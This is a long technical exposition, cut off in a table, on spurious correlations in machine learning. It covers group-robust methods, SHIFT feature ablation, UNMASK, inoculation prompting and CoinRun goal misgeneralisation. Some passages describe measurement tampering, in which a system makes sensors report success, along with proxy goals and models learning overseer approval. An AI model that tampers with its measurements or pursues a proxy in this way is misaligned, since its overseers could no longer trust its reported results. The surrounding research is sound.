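Earlier work had reported that refitting the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even on held-out data with the same group imbalance as the training set. This suggested that the repair needed neither a balanced sample nor any other shifted data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated the finding in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

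Their first hypothesis concerned neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of a class tend to bunch around a single average late in training. Held-out examples don't bunch this way, so a last layer fitted to them might rely less on the majority groups. But networks trained on four datasets showed no strong evidence of collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

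They then varied the group ratio, which is the size of a minority group divided by the size of a majority group. At a ratio of 0.05, the spurious feature matches the label in about 95% of examples. They set the ratio separately for the training set and the held-out set, at values from 0.05 to 1, while keeping the amount of data the same. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set had the higher ratio, and it did harm when the held-out set had the lower one. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after a refit at a given ratio correlated at above 0.9 with that of a network trained entirely at that ratio.

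The earlier successes had other causes. On Waterbirds, the researchers refitted on part of the validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they started from networks weakened by a poor class-balancing method, which left room for improvement.

Another method, automatic feature reweighting, refits on held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training set, but weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigns to the correct label and γ is a hyperparameter. At γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. This balances the groups to the extent that low p marks distinguishing examples, which JTT also assumes.

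Equal groups are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio of group sizes approached 1. But Hill and colleagues' experiments don't suggest that refitting the last layer helps when the sample is no better balanced than the training data, unless the refit also reweights the examples.

### The sample used for tuning

Methods that train without group labels can depend heavily on them for tuning, as JTT does on Waterbirds. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. LfF fell from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA and from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds. Ordinary training scored 47.2% on CelebA, but it had an advantage because they had tuned it for worst-group accuracy. They found that tuning for average accuracy tends to select longer training and a weaker penalty on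 large weights, both of which help a network fit the training set completely.

Even when data is used only to choose a setting, it can supply exactly the information that the training set lacks. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, EIIL relied mostly on shape and LfF mostly on colour, whichever feature was intended. A researcher with a few dozen digits in which shape and colour disagree could run both methods, keep the better one, and get a reasonable classifier on both CMNIST and MCOLOR. The researcher could then truthfully report that neither method used group labels in training, although the choice between them depended on those digits.

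The tuning sample can be small. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. The smaller numbers make worst-group accuracy hard to estimate. A tenth of the validation set contains about 13 waterbirds on land, and if a model's true accuracy on that group is 85%, the estimate has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 13) ≈ 0.10,

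or 10 percentage points. This is good enough to reject a setting that scores 50% but not to choose between 80% and 87%. On CelebA, JTT reached 82.2% with 993 validation images, of which only about nine would have been blond men.

### Tuning without group labels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, propose a criterion that needs no group labels. It is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever label the model handles worst:

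worst-class accuracy = minimum over all labels y of P(model is correct | label y)

On six datasets, using worst-class accuracy to decide when to stop training gave a worst-group test accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below the best at any stopping point. Using overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

This is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence about spurious features in particular, because only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MetaShift, contain a spurious correlation by Yang and colleagues' classification. On CelebA the criterion lost 5.0 points. On MetaShift it lost 1.5, compared with 1.9 for overall accuracy, so there was little room for improvement. Worst-class accuracy is most useful when the main problem is that a model performs poorly on a rare label.

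Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy can fail completely when each label has its own majority group. Suppose a Waterbirds validation set has the same proportions as the training set. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds, so its worst-class accuracy is 95% even though its worst-group accuracy is zero. It would be selected over a classifier that uses only the bird and is right 93% of the time in every group.

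Yang and colleagues also compared 20 methods on 12 datasets with no group labels for training or validation, and selected models by worst-class accuracy. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for JTT and 52.9% for LfF. DFR had the highest average, 66.2%, when it balanced the classes instead of the groups. It scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, where balancing the classes is enough because half of each class in the validation set is already on each background.

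In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) replace the group labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased model. To build this model, they pretrain a network on unlabeled images, freeze it, and train only a linear classifier on top, which is meant to pick up the spurious feature without fitting every training example. They then sort the validation examples by true label and by the biased model's prediction, and score each candidate model by the average or minimum of its accuracies in the resulting cells.

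The table shows how the criterion behaves on Lin and colleagues' digits. It gives two candidate models' averages over the cells for each feature the biased model might follow.

| Candidate model | Biased model follows colour | Biased model follows shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses shape only | 75% | 50% |
| Uses colour only | 50% | 85% |

The criterion favours whichever feature the biased model did not learn. It needs no group labels, but it assumes, as JTT does, that a weak model follows the spurious feature. It also needs validation examples in which the features disagree. Tsirigotis and colleagues warn that it fails if the biased model fits the whole training set, because the score then becomes ordinary accuracy.

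They use the same biased model in training. If it follows colour and predicts a 1, the label is 1 in 85% of cases, so they add log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 to the main network's log-odds for that label. The main network then only has to learn what colour doesn't explain, and they remove the added term at test time. The full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, with no group labels at any stage, so the assumption about the biased model seems to suit both datasets.

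### Unlabelled inputs and a few labels

Inputs on which the features disagree can help even before anyone labels them. DivDis trains several classifiers as output layers, called heads, on one network. To make the heads disagree on the unlabelled inputs, it trains them so that their predictions on those inputs carry as little information about each other as possible. A further term in the loss keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix, so that a head can't differ from the others by giving every input the same label.

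The measure of shared information is mutual information. If two heads each predict both labels half the time and agree on a share a of the inputs, it equals

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits.

Suppose one head classifies by the bird and the other by the background. On balanced images they agree half the time and share no information, so this pair is ideal. If 95% of the unlabelled images have matching backgrounds, they share 0.71 bits, and training would favour a pair that disagrees more often, even if one of its heads uses a feature irrelevant to the task. Under complete correlation, the bird and background heads share a full bit, as two identical heads would.

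This helps explain the trouble that *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found with correlated unlabelled images. Methods also differed in the range of unlabelled data that suited them. On standard tests, using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and the best choice depended on the unlabelled data. Training more heads did not solve these problems in practice.

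Once the heads exist, a few labels can choose between them. With two heads and two labels, only inputs on which the heads disagree are informative, and each correct label there supports one head. Suppose one head always follows the intended feature, the other always follows the spurious one, and each label is independently wrong with probability e. If the designers label n such inputs, with n odd, and keep the head that matches more labels, they choose wrongly with probability

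P(wrong choice) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) · eᵏ · (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n labels. The number of labels needed for a 99% chance of choosing correctly rises quickly with e:

| Share of wrong labels | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 30% | 31 |
| 40% | about 130 |

If all 16 labels that Lee and colleagues used on Waterbirds fell on inputs where the heads disagree, they would be more than enough at an error rate of 20%. At 30%, choosing a head with those labels would give the wrong one about one time in 20. If inputs are labelled at random and the heads disagree on 5% of them, it takes 20 labels on average to get one that helps choose between the heads.

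Choosing the right head depends on the annotators' error rate on the distinguishing examples, e, which can be much higher than their overall error rate. Suppose annotators glance at each photograph and label most birds on water as waterbirds. They would be right on 95% of images like those in the training set, but wrong on most of the images where the heads disagree. When e is above 50%, adding labels makes choosing the wrong head more likely.

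Imperfect heads have a similar effect to imperfect labels. If the better head is right on only 80% of the disagreements, it matches a perfect label 80% of the time, so the choice again takes 13 labels. Labels also cannot show that either head follows the intended feature. If one head follows the background and the other follows the bird's colour, the vote will select whichever does better on the labelled inputs.

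### Samples that do not separate the features

Group labels do not help if the sample lacks examples that distinguish the features. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained networks to name the shape of an object held by a robotic arm, with each shape appearing in only two of six colours. The validation set had the same gaps, while the test set included every combination. Group DRO, with group labels for both training and validation, scored 31.2%, and ordinary training scored 31.9%. Both scores are close to one third, the share of shape-colour combinations in the training set. Tsirigotis and colleagues' own method scored 59.6%, which they attribute to pretraining, since their biased model did not recover the colours well in this test.

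A sample can also differ from the training data in the wrong respect. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. This clearly improved its accuracy on objects in front of paintings, but hardly changed its accuracy on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object. ImageNet-R is difficult mainly for reasons other than its backgrounds, so it is a poor test of whether a network relies on the background.

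Even a sample with a larger share of distinguishing examples than the training set may have too few to favour the intended feature. The Waterbirds classifier that looks only at the bird is right 93% of the time, so it beats the background-only classifier only on samples where more than 7% of the images are distinguishing examples. A sample with 6% is shifted relative to the training set's 5%, but choosing by average accuracy on it would still select the background-only classifier. In the digit example, the sample favours shape only if colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of cases.

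Designers can check for this problem by comparing how a new sample and ordinary validation data rank a set of models. In the digit example, replacing a shape-only model with a colour-only one raises accuracy on ordinary data from 75% to 85%. If accuracy also rises on the new sample, colour is still the better predictor there, and designers cannot use the sample to select shape. With real networks, a similar ranking is only a warning sign, because better training can improve accuracy on both whichever feature the models use.

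## Assuming people can recognise the spurious feature

A designer can sometimes reject a feature without seeing an example where it misleads. Suppose a classifier has to tell nurses' biographies from professors', and in the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A designer who finds that the classifier responds to the word "she" can tell that something is wrong without seeing a male nurse's biography.

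Lin and colleagues' theorem limits what a method can work out from inputs and labels, but the designer also knows what the labels are supposed to mean and could use that knowledge to recognise the spurious feature. A second team could have the same biographies and the same 0s and 1s but use 1 to mean "woman". A method that uses only the data has to give both teams the same classifier, but a person can tell the first team to remove the features that respond to pronouns and the second team to keep them.

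A repair of this kind rests on four premises:

- Someone can isolate the features that the model uses.
- Someone can describe each of those features correctly.
- The description is enough to decide whether the feature belongs to the task.
- Removing the unwanted features leaves the intended ones working.

### Classifiers that give the same answers

AI safety researchers call the underlying problem "discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers". Let D be the full range of inputs on which a classifier will be used, and let A be the ambiguous part of it, where the intended and the spurious feature agree. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on A if

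C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in A.

Only one of the two classifiers reaches its answers in the intended way. Researchers must determine which is more accurate on D. They may look at the classifiers' internal activations, but they may not use any labelled example on which the two differ.

In the hard version, they have no inputs from D outside A, though they may use general text, such as a language model's training corpus. In the relaxed version, they also have unlabelled inputs from the rest of D. The relaxed version allows the way DivDis trains its heads, but not the few labels it uses to choose between them.

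### SHIFT on professional biographies

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) tackles a simple case of the hard version with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The work is partly motivated by language models trained on human feedback, where an overseer's approval and genuinely desirable behaviour may predict the reward equally well.

They used biographies that record a person's profession and gender. The training set had only male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so the correlation was complete. A balanced test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The repair went as follows:

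1. Use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the model's activations. Each activation vector x becomes a sum of directions vᵢ with strengths fᵢ(x), most of them zero, plus a constant b and an unexplained remainder ε(x):

   x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies.
3. Read about each important feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
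4. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting their strengths to zero.
5. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

The contribution in step 2 is the change in loss that ablation would cause:

effect of feature i = [−log C(y | x) with fᵢ = 0] − [−log C(y | x)]

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and would give it 0.70 without the feature, the effect is 0.357 − 0.051 ≈ 0.31. Running the model once for every feature would be slow, so Marks and colleagues approximated the effects from gradients.

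This left 67 features. For each, they looked at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if the classifier ignored gender.

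| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

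Concept bottleneck probing, an earlier method, lets the classifier see only how close a text's representation is to each of a list of concepts.

The profession and gender columns together show where the gains came from. On male professors and female nurses, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. On the other two groups, it is right about exactly one of them. Hence, in percentage points,

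accuracy on groups like the training data = profession + gender − 50
accuracy on distinguishing examples = profession − gender + 50

The original classifier was right on 99.3% of biographies like those in training and on 24.5% of the distinguishing ones. Ablation lowered the first figure to 92.5% and raised the second to 84.5%. Retraining on completely correlated data then raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%, because with most of the gender features gone, the classifier could fit the labels only through what remained.

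Marks and colleagues also conclude that their judgments were as good as a selection made with balanced data, since both gave 88.5% accuracy on profession. The worst-group figures seem to favour the human judgments by 13 points, but the 62.9% can't be right if the four groups were equally large. Whichever group had that accuracy, the other columns would imply that another group's accuracy was above 100%.

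SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data without using any labelled biographies that break the correlation between gender and profession. This result comes from one task and one very small model, with a spurious feature that almost anyone would recognise.

### Isolating the features

The same procedure failed when applied to single neurons. Marks and colleagues found essentially none of the neurons interpretable and gave up judging them. Even when they used the balanced set to pick 55 neurons, ablating those left worst-group accuracy at 41.5%. A neuron usually helps represent many things, so ablating it removes part of each.

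Sparse autoencoders do better but miss part of what the model represents. In these experiments, they left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. If information about gender is in the unexplained part, nobody can read it or ablate it as a feature.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, simulated a poor autoencoder by keeping only 4,096 of an autoencoder's 32,768 features. They used the balanced set to choose which features to ablate, so human misjudgment could not affect the result.

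| Autoencoder | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut to 4,096 features | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Cut to 4,096 features, then retraining | 80.0 | 68.8 | 57.1 |
| Cut, then tuned on similar text | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |
| Full width, tuned on similar text | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |

Here retraining the classifier hardly changed its use of gender, because enough of the gender signal remained and training on the ambiguous biographies did not penalise using it. A judge who correctly marks every visible gender feature as spurious may therefore still leave the classifier biased.

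The tuning used 8 million tokens that a search program retrieved from The Pile, a large general text collection, because they resembled five of the biographies. The tuning recovered most of the loss. Muhamed and colleagues report that it also improved the full-width autoencoder's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. However, the 76.0% and the figures beside it are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, which suggests that Muhamed and colleagues took them from the earlier work. If so, the comparison also mixes features chosen by human judgment with features chosen using balanced data.

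### Describing the features

In step 3, Marks and colleagues read passages from The Pile, not from the biographies. The Pile includes text about male nurses and female professors, so one could object that SHIFT still relies on distinguishing examples, just from a different source. A reader can tell that a feature means "woman" and not "nurse" because it is active on text about all kinds of women, and the training set doesn't provide that evidence. On this view, SHIFT is closer to the relaxed version of the problem than to the hard one.

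Marks and colleagues point out that they used no extra labels and no extra inputs from the biographies dataset. The ambiguous biographies would probably also have been enough to recognise the spurious features. Some of these features are active only on female pronouns, and a reader could notice that from biographies of female nurses alone. Those biographies could not rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but it would be strange for a language model to represent that. With larger models and subtler behaviours, such alternatives might be harder to dismiss.

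The reply is plausible for interpreting features, and repeating step 3 with only the ambiguous biographies would test it. It doesn't address how the autoencoders were trained, which also involved The Pile. Suppose "woman" and "nurse" correspond to two perpendicular directions, and in some collection of texts both are always present with strength a or both absent. Representing them as two features gives a penalty of 2a under the usual sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activations with strength √2·a ≈ 1.41a. An autoencoder trained only on such texts would tend to merge the two, leaving no separate gender feature to describe.

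Descriptions of real features can also be wrong. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a network to recognise 70 families of aircraft and examined the 50 image patches that most activated each feature. One feature mostly responds to rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engine, and Sharma calls the descriptions approximate because of such mixtures. All 50 of this feature's patches show Boeing 737s. A judge who read "landing gear" would keep the feature, but could not tell from the patches whether it responds to landing gear or to something else that photographs of 737s share.

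### Judging from a description

Gender is an easy case because people can tell it is spurious once it is correctly described. A harder case is a classifier that should label factual statements as true or false, trained on statements that people can check. The intended feature is truth. A possible spurious feature is "true according to smart humans", which gives the same answers throughout the training data but fails on questions where those humans are wrong.

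Suppose someone isolates a feature and collects the statements that activate it most, and the judge recognises them all as true. The judge can only compare the feature with what people believe, so they couldn't tell whether it represents truth or human belief. SHIFT would then have replaced the problem of choosing between two classifiers with the equally hard problem of choosing between two features. Some related cues would still reveal that the classifier relies on human belief. For example, the judge would have good reason to worry if the classifier's verdict on a statement depended on how clever the person asking was.

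Other cases fall between these two, such as measurement tampering, where a system makes the sensors report success without achieving it. Suppose a classifier is meant to predict whether a valuable object is still in a vault, but actually predicts what the cameras will show. Its answers would depend on a representation of the cameras, whatever the input. A classifier that tracks the object itself would need that representation less. Checking whether an answer depends on cameras seems much easier than checking whether it depends on truth.

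A judge can also reject a feature that the model needs, such as the word overlap that Joshi and colleagues erased. To avoid this mistake, the judge has to know how the model combines the feature with others, which a description of the feature alone doesn't show.

For images, researchers have collected such judgments from crowd workers. In Salient ImageNet, workers saw the photographs that most activated a unit in an image network, with heat maps of the region responsible. They labelled the feature core if the highlighted region belonged to the main object, and spurious if it belonged to the background or another object. This test is sensible for a bird on water, where the spurious feature is in the background.

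A heat map is a poor way to identify cues that have no location of their own, such as the sharpness of the picture or a colour cast from a particular camera. The map may cover the whole image, or it may happen to fall on the object and lead workers to call the cue core. In the coloured digits, shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so a heat map would highlight the digit whichever of the two the network used.

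### Removing the features

Sharma also tested the effect of removing each of eight hand-picked features, using the 50 patches that activated it most. Suppressing the feature everywhere in the image lowered the correct aircraft's score by 0.098 on average and changed none of the predictions. Blurring the corresponding part of the photograph and its surroundings lowered the score by 4.503 and changed 22.0% of predictions. Blurring a random region of the same size changed 4.5% of predictions.

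The features therefore pointed to parts of the image that matter, but none was decisive by itself. Sharma attributes this to the network drawing on evidence from several features and locations. Blurring a region also removes cues unrelated to the chosen feature. The study covers one network, one dataset and eight features chosen for being easy to interpret, so it can't show how common this is.

Redundancy among features affects how a repair should be tested. If ten features carry the same spurious cue, ablating any one of them may leave every answer unchanged, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the cue. SHIFT avoided this problem by ablating 55 features together, but that made it more likely that some of them also carried useful information. Losing that information may partly explain the 7 points SHIFT lost on the familiar biographies.

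### A language model as the judge

Reading features by hand is slow. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. For each feature, they gave Claude the five passages that activated the feature most, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five words the feature promoted most. Claude then scored from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to gender and to profession.

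Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples and adjusted the prompt where the model disagreed with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If the model and the researchers each called half of the features related, these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79% of them. The model also tended to score related features 0. This error is harmful for profession, the intended concept, because the repair ablates features that seem unrelated to it. To limit the damage, Karvonen and colleagues counted any score of 1 or more as related.

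Their purpose was to compare autoencoders, and they turned SHIFT into a benchmark with the score

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original),

where each A is accuracy at the intended task: after ablation, before it, and for a classifier trained on the intended concept directly. By this measure, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 without retraining. A second benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, extends the idea to datasets without a spurious correlation. It ablates the features linked to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

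Better isolation seems achievable, since two newer kinds of autoencoder, TopK and JumpReLU, beat the standard kind on both benchmarks. A single TopK autoencoder was enough for good results, whereas Marks and colleagues had used many autoencoders throughout the model.

Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for targeted probe perturbation, so the filter may be almost dispensable for ranking autoencoders. But without the filter, SHIFT selects features with a classifier trained to predict gender. If gender and profession were perfectly correlated, that classifier would be the same as one trained to predict profession, so this version requires biographies in which the two differ.

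A language model has learned from text what professions and genders are, so it can judge whether a feature is unwanted. To do this, it needs the same information about the task as a human would. Here the prompt named both concepts, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have noticed an unexpected cue.

### Stability under resampling

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) look for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for recognising one class, without using a judge. They keep only the components that don't depend on which example images they used.

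They delete each image of the class with probability 0.6, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component stays in the circuit if the method would select it in more than a share τ of such samples, with τ = 0.95. It is certified as outside the circuit if the method would leave it out just as reliably. Components in between are dropped as undecided. With p as the deletion probability, the decisions that remain hold for any change of up to r images, where

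r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋ = ⌊0.598/0.511⌋ = 1.

Adding, removing or replacing any single image would therefore not change them. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

In the circuit for digital watches, the stable components respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones respond to hands and wrists. On ImageNet, the stable circuits reached 95% accuracy with about half as many components as ordinary circuits, which reached 83%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the stable circuits reached 94% and the ordinary ones 60%.

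Anani and colleagues measure these accuracies only on images of each circuit's own class, so the digital watch circuit would score 100% even if it predicted "digital watch" for every image. The full network scored 7% on the difficult photographs, so part of the improvement may come from removing the evidence for other classes.

Stability distinguishes wrists from dials only because some of the watches are not on wrists. If every photograph showed a wrist, the wrist component could be selected in every sample and would be accepted along with the dial. The same would happen to pronouns in the biographies of female nurses. An intended feature that matters for only a few unusual examples could also be dropped. Resampling shows that a component is consistently important for the examples at hand, and when the intended and spurious features are completely correlated, this is equally true of both.

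### Editing the cue out of the text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine a language model's suggestions with a causal test of whether the classifier uses them. Their procedure for text classifiers has five stages:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
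2. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening test looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A pattern passes if the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often there.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls by enough, the pattern counts as used.
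5. The confirmed patterns define groups for a repair method such as Deep Feature Reweighting.

The models did not use every pattern that was associated with the label. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT, a standard language model, used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained more thoroughly, used six. Neither used the pattern with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although it multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten.

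With these groups, BERT reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% on CivilComments, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups. The discovery stage had found patterns for six of the eight demographic identities that define the hand-labelled groups, but not for "male" or "female". Erasing the confirmed patterns directly from BERT's representations lowered ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points, which is further evidence that a correctly identified feature can be hard to remove.

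The procedure as a whole needs partial correlation. Stage 3 estimates

P(model predicts y | pattern present, correct label is not y),

and under complete correlation there are no examples from which to estimate it. Stage 5 fails for the same reason, since some of the groups would be empty.

Stage 4 could still run. Changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography produces a biography of a male nurse, and whoever makes the edit knows that the label should remain "nurse". The edited biography is a new distinguishing example, made from knowledge of the task rather than collected. That knowledge is good but imperfect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits on the sentence-pair task, 94 kept the correct label.

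Ravuru and Srivastava use a test on film reviews to argue that their method doesn't report a problem where there is none. Words with strong links to positive or negative reviews passed the statistical tests, but removing them changed the classifier's output very little, so the method reported that the classifier used none of the 13 patterns tested. They argue that such words express the sentiment the task is meant to measure. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the editing instructions already included the decision that sentiment is what matters. If an editor replaces "wonderful" with "superb", an unchanged prediction shows that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular word.

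The causal test therefore shows that a pattern is used, while the language model judges in stages 1 and 4 whether it is unwanted. A later analysis by Ravuru and Srivastava shows why that judgment matters. They ran the discovery stages on pairs of better and worse chatbot replies. In the safety category, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which they count among the spurious correlations. This pattern combines an apology, which designers might well agree shouldn't earn a higher rating, with a refusal, which is often what they want when a request is dangerous.

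The patterns also have to be simple enough to express in a line of code. This works for length, word counts and particular phrases, but usually not for a topic or a writer's tone. Uncertainty remains because the edits can change other properties of the text along with the pattern. When several patterns occur together, the editor removes them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes.

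### Naming the unwanted trait during training

If people can describe the spurious feature before training, they may not need to look inside the model. In October 2025, two teams published a method called inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each prompt during fine-tuning, then left it out at test time. Inoculation prompting names the feature that designers don't want the model to learn, whereas the prompts in the feature-strength experiments on text classifiers named the intended feature.

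In one experiment, every reply in the training data was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data teaches a model to do both. Another model was trained with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered English questions in capitals but mostly in English.

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most where the model gives the data low probability. Suppose the model would start a reply in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. One example pushes the model towards Spanish in proportion to 1 minus this probability, so the instruction reduces that factor from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so they remain as unlikely as before, and the model learns to use them as a general habit.

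Another experiment applied the method to a typical spurious correlation. A model was trained to predict the ratings of restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience had higher ratings. The training instruction told the model to rate such reviews higher. When the researchers tested the model without the instruction, on data with the correlation reversed, it was more accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way. The instruction already accounted for the correlation, so training put less pressure on the model to learn it as a general rule for rating reviews.

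The method doesn't require isolating or removing any internal feature, but it works only if designers name the right cue. Spanish and capitals were completely correlated, and nothing in the replies shows which one is the mistake. By the same reasoning, an instruction to write in capitals would produce a model that answers in Spanish. If designers of the restaurant model named noise when the actual cue was ambience, the link with ambience would stay as surprising as before, and the model would still learn it.

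The instruction also has to elicit the unwanted behaviour from the model before training. Instructions that did so more strongly tended to prevent the behaviour better after training. Designers can check this with little effort by trying an instruction on the untrained model. A successful check shows that the model can respond to the cue they named, but it would not reveal a cue that nobody thought of.

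## Why behaviour leaves a learned goal underdetermined

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over many steps, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. A reward function assigns the rewards, and the agent's policy determines its action in each situation. If a trained agent pursues some outcome across many situations, that outcome is its learned goal. This may be the goal the designers intended or a proxy goal, whose pursuit earned as much reward in training but which differs from the intended goal in other situations. As with features, the agent's behaviour in training can be consistent with both goals.

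### The CoinRun agent

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Reach the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward, much as two perfectly correlated features fit the same labels.

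When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and measured how often the agent got the moved coin. It did so in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but an agent that only tried to move right would also often get the coin, because the way to the right often leads through it. A simple script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it could be because the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead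 ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it randomly in 2% of the training levels. A separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. The network could therefore learn to pursue the coin, but the original levels never rewarded it for doing so instead of going right.

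Whether an agent has misgeneralised also depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow objects.

### Many rewards, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions fit an agent's policy, even when the observer knows that the policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would collect more reward.

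The simplest pays zero for everything. Every policy then collects the maximum, so any behaviour at all is optimal. (Another constant works too if all episodes last equally long. Otherwise it rewards the agent for ending the game sooner or later.)

A less trivial case is potential-based shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which must be zero where the episode ends. Then change the reward for every step from a state s to a state s′:

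R₂ = R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose, for example, that a corridor has three squares: a start, a middle and a coin. R₁ gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, γ is 0.9, and the squares' potentials are 2, 5 and 0, in that order.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Middle to coin | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
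| Middle back to start | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |
| Waiting at the start | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |

R₂ looks like a different goal. It pays for moving right, penalises moving back, and halves the reward for the coin. But the discounted totals for whole routes tell a different story:

| Route | Total under R₁ | Total under R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
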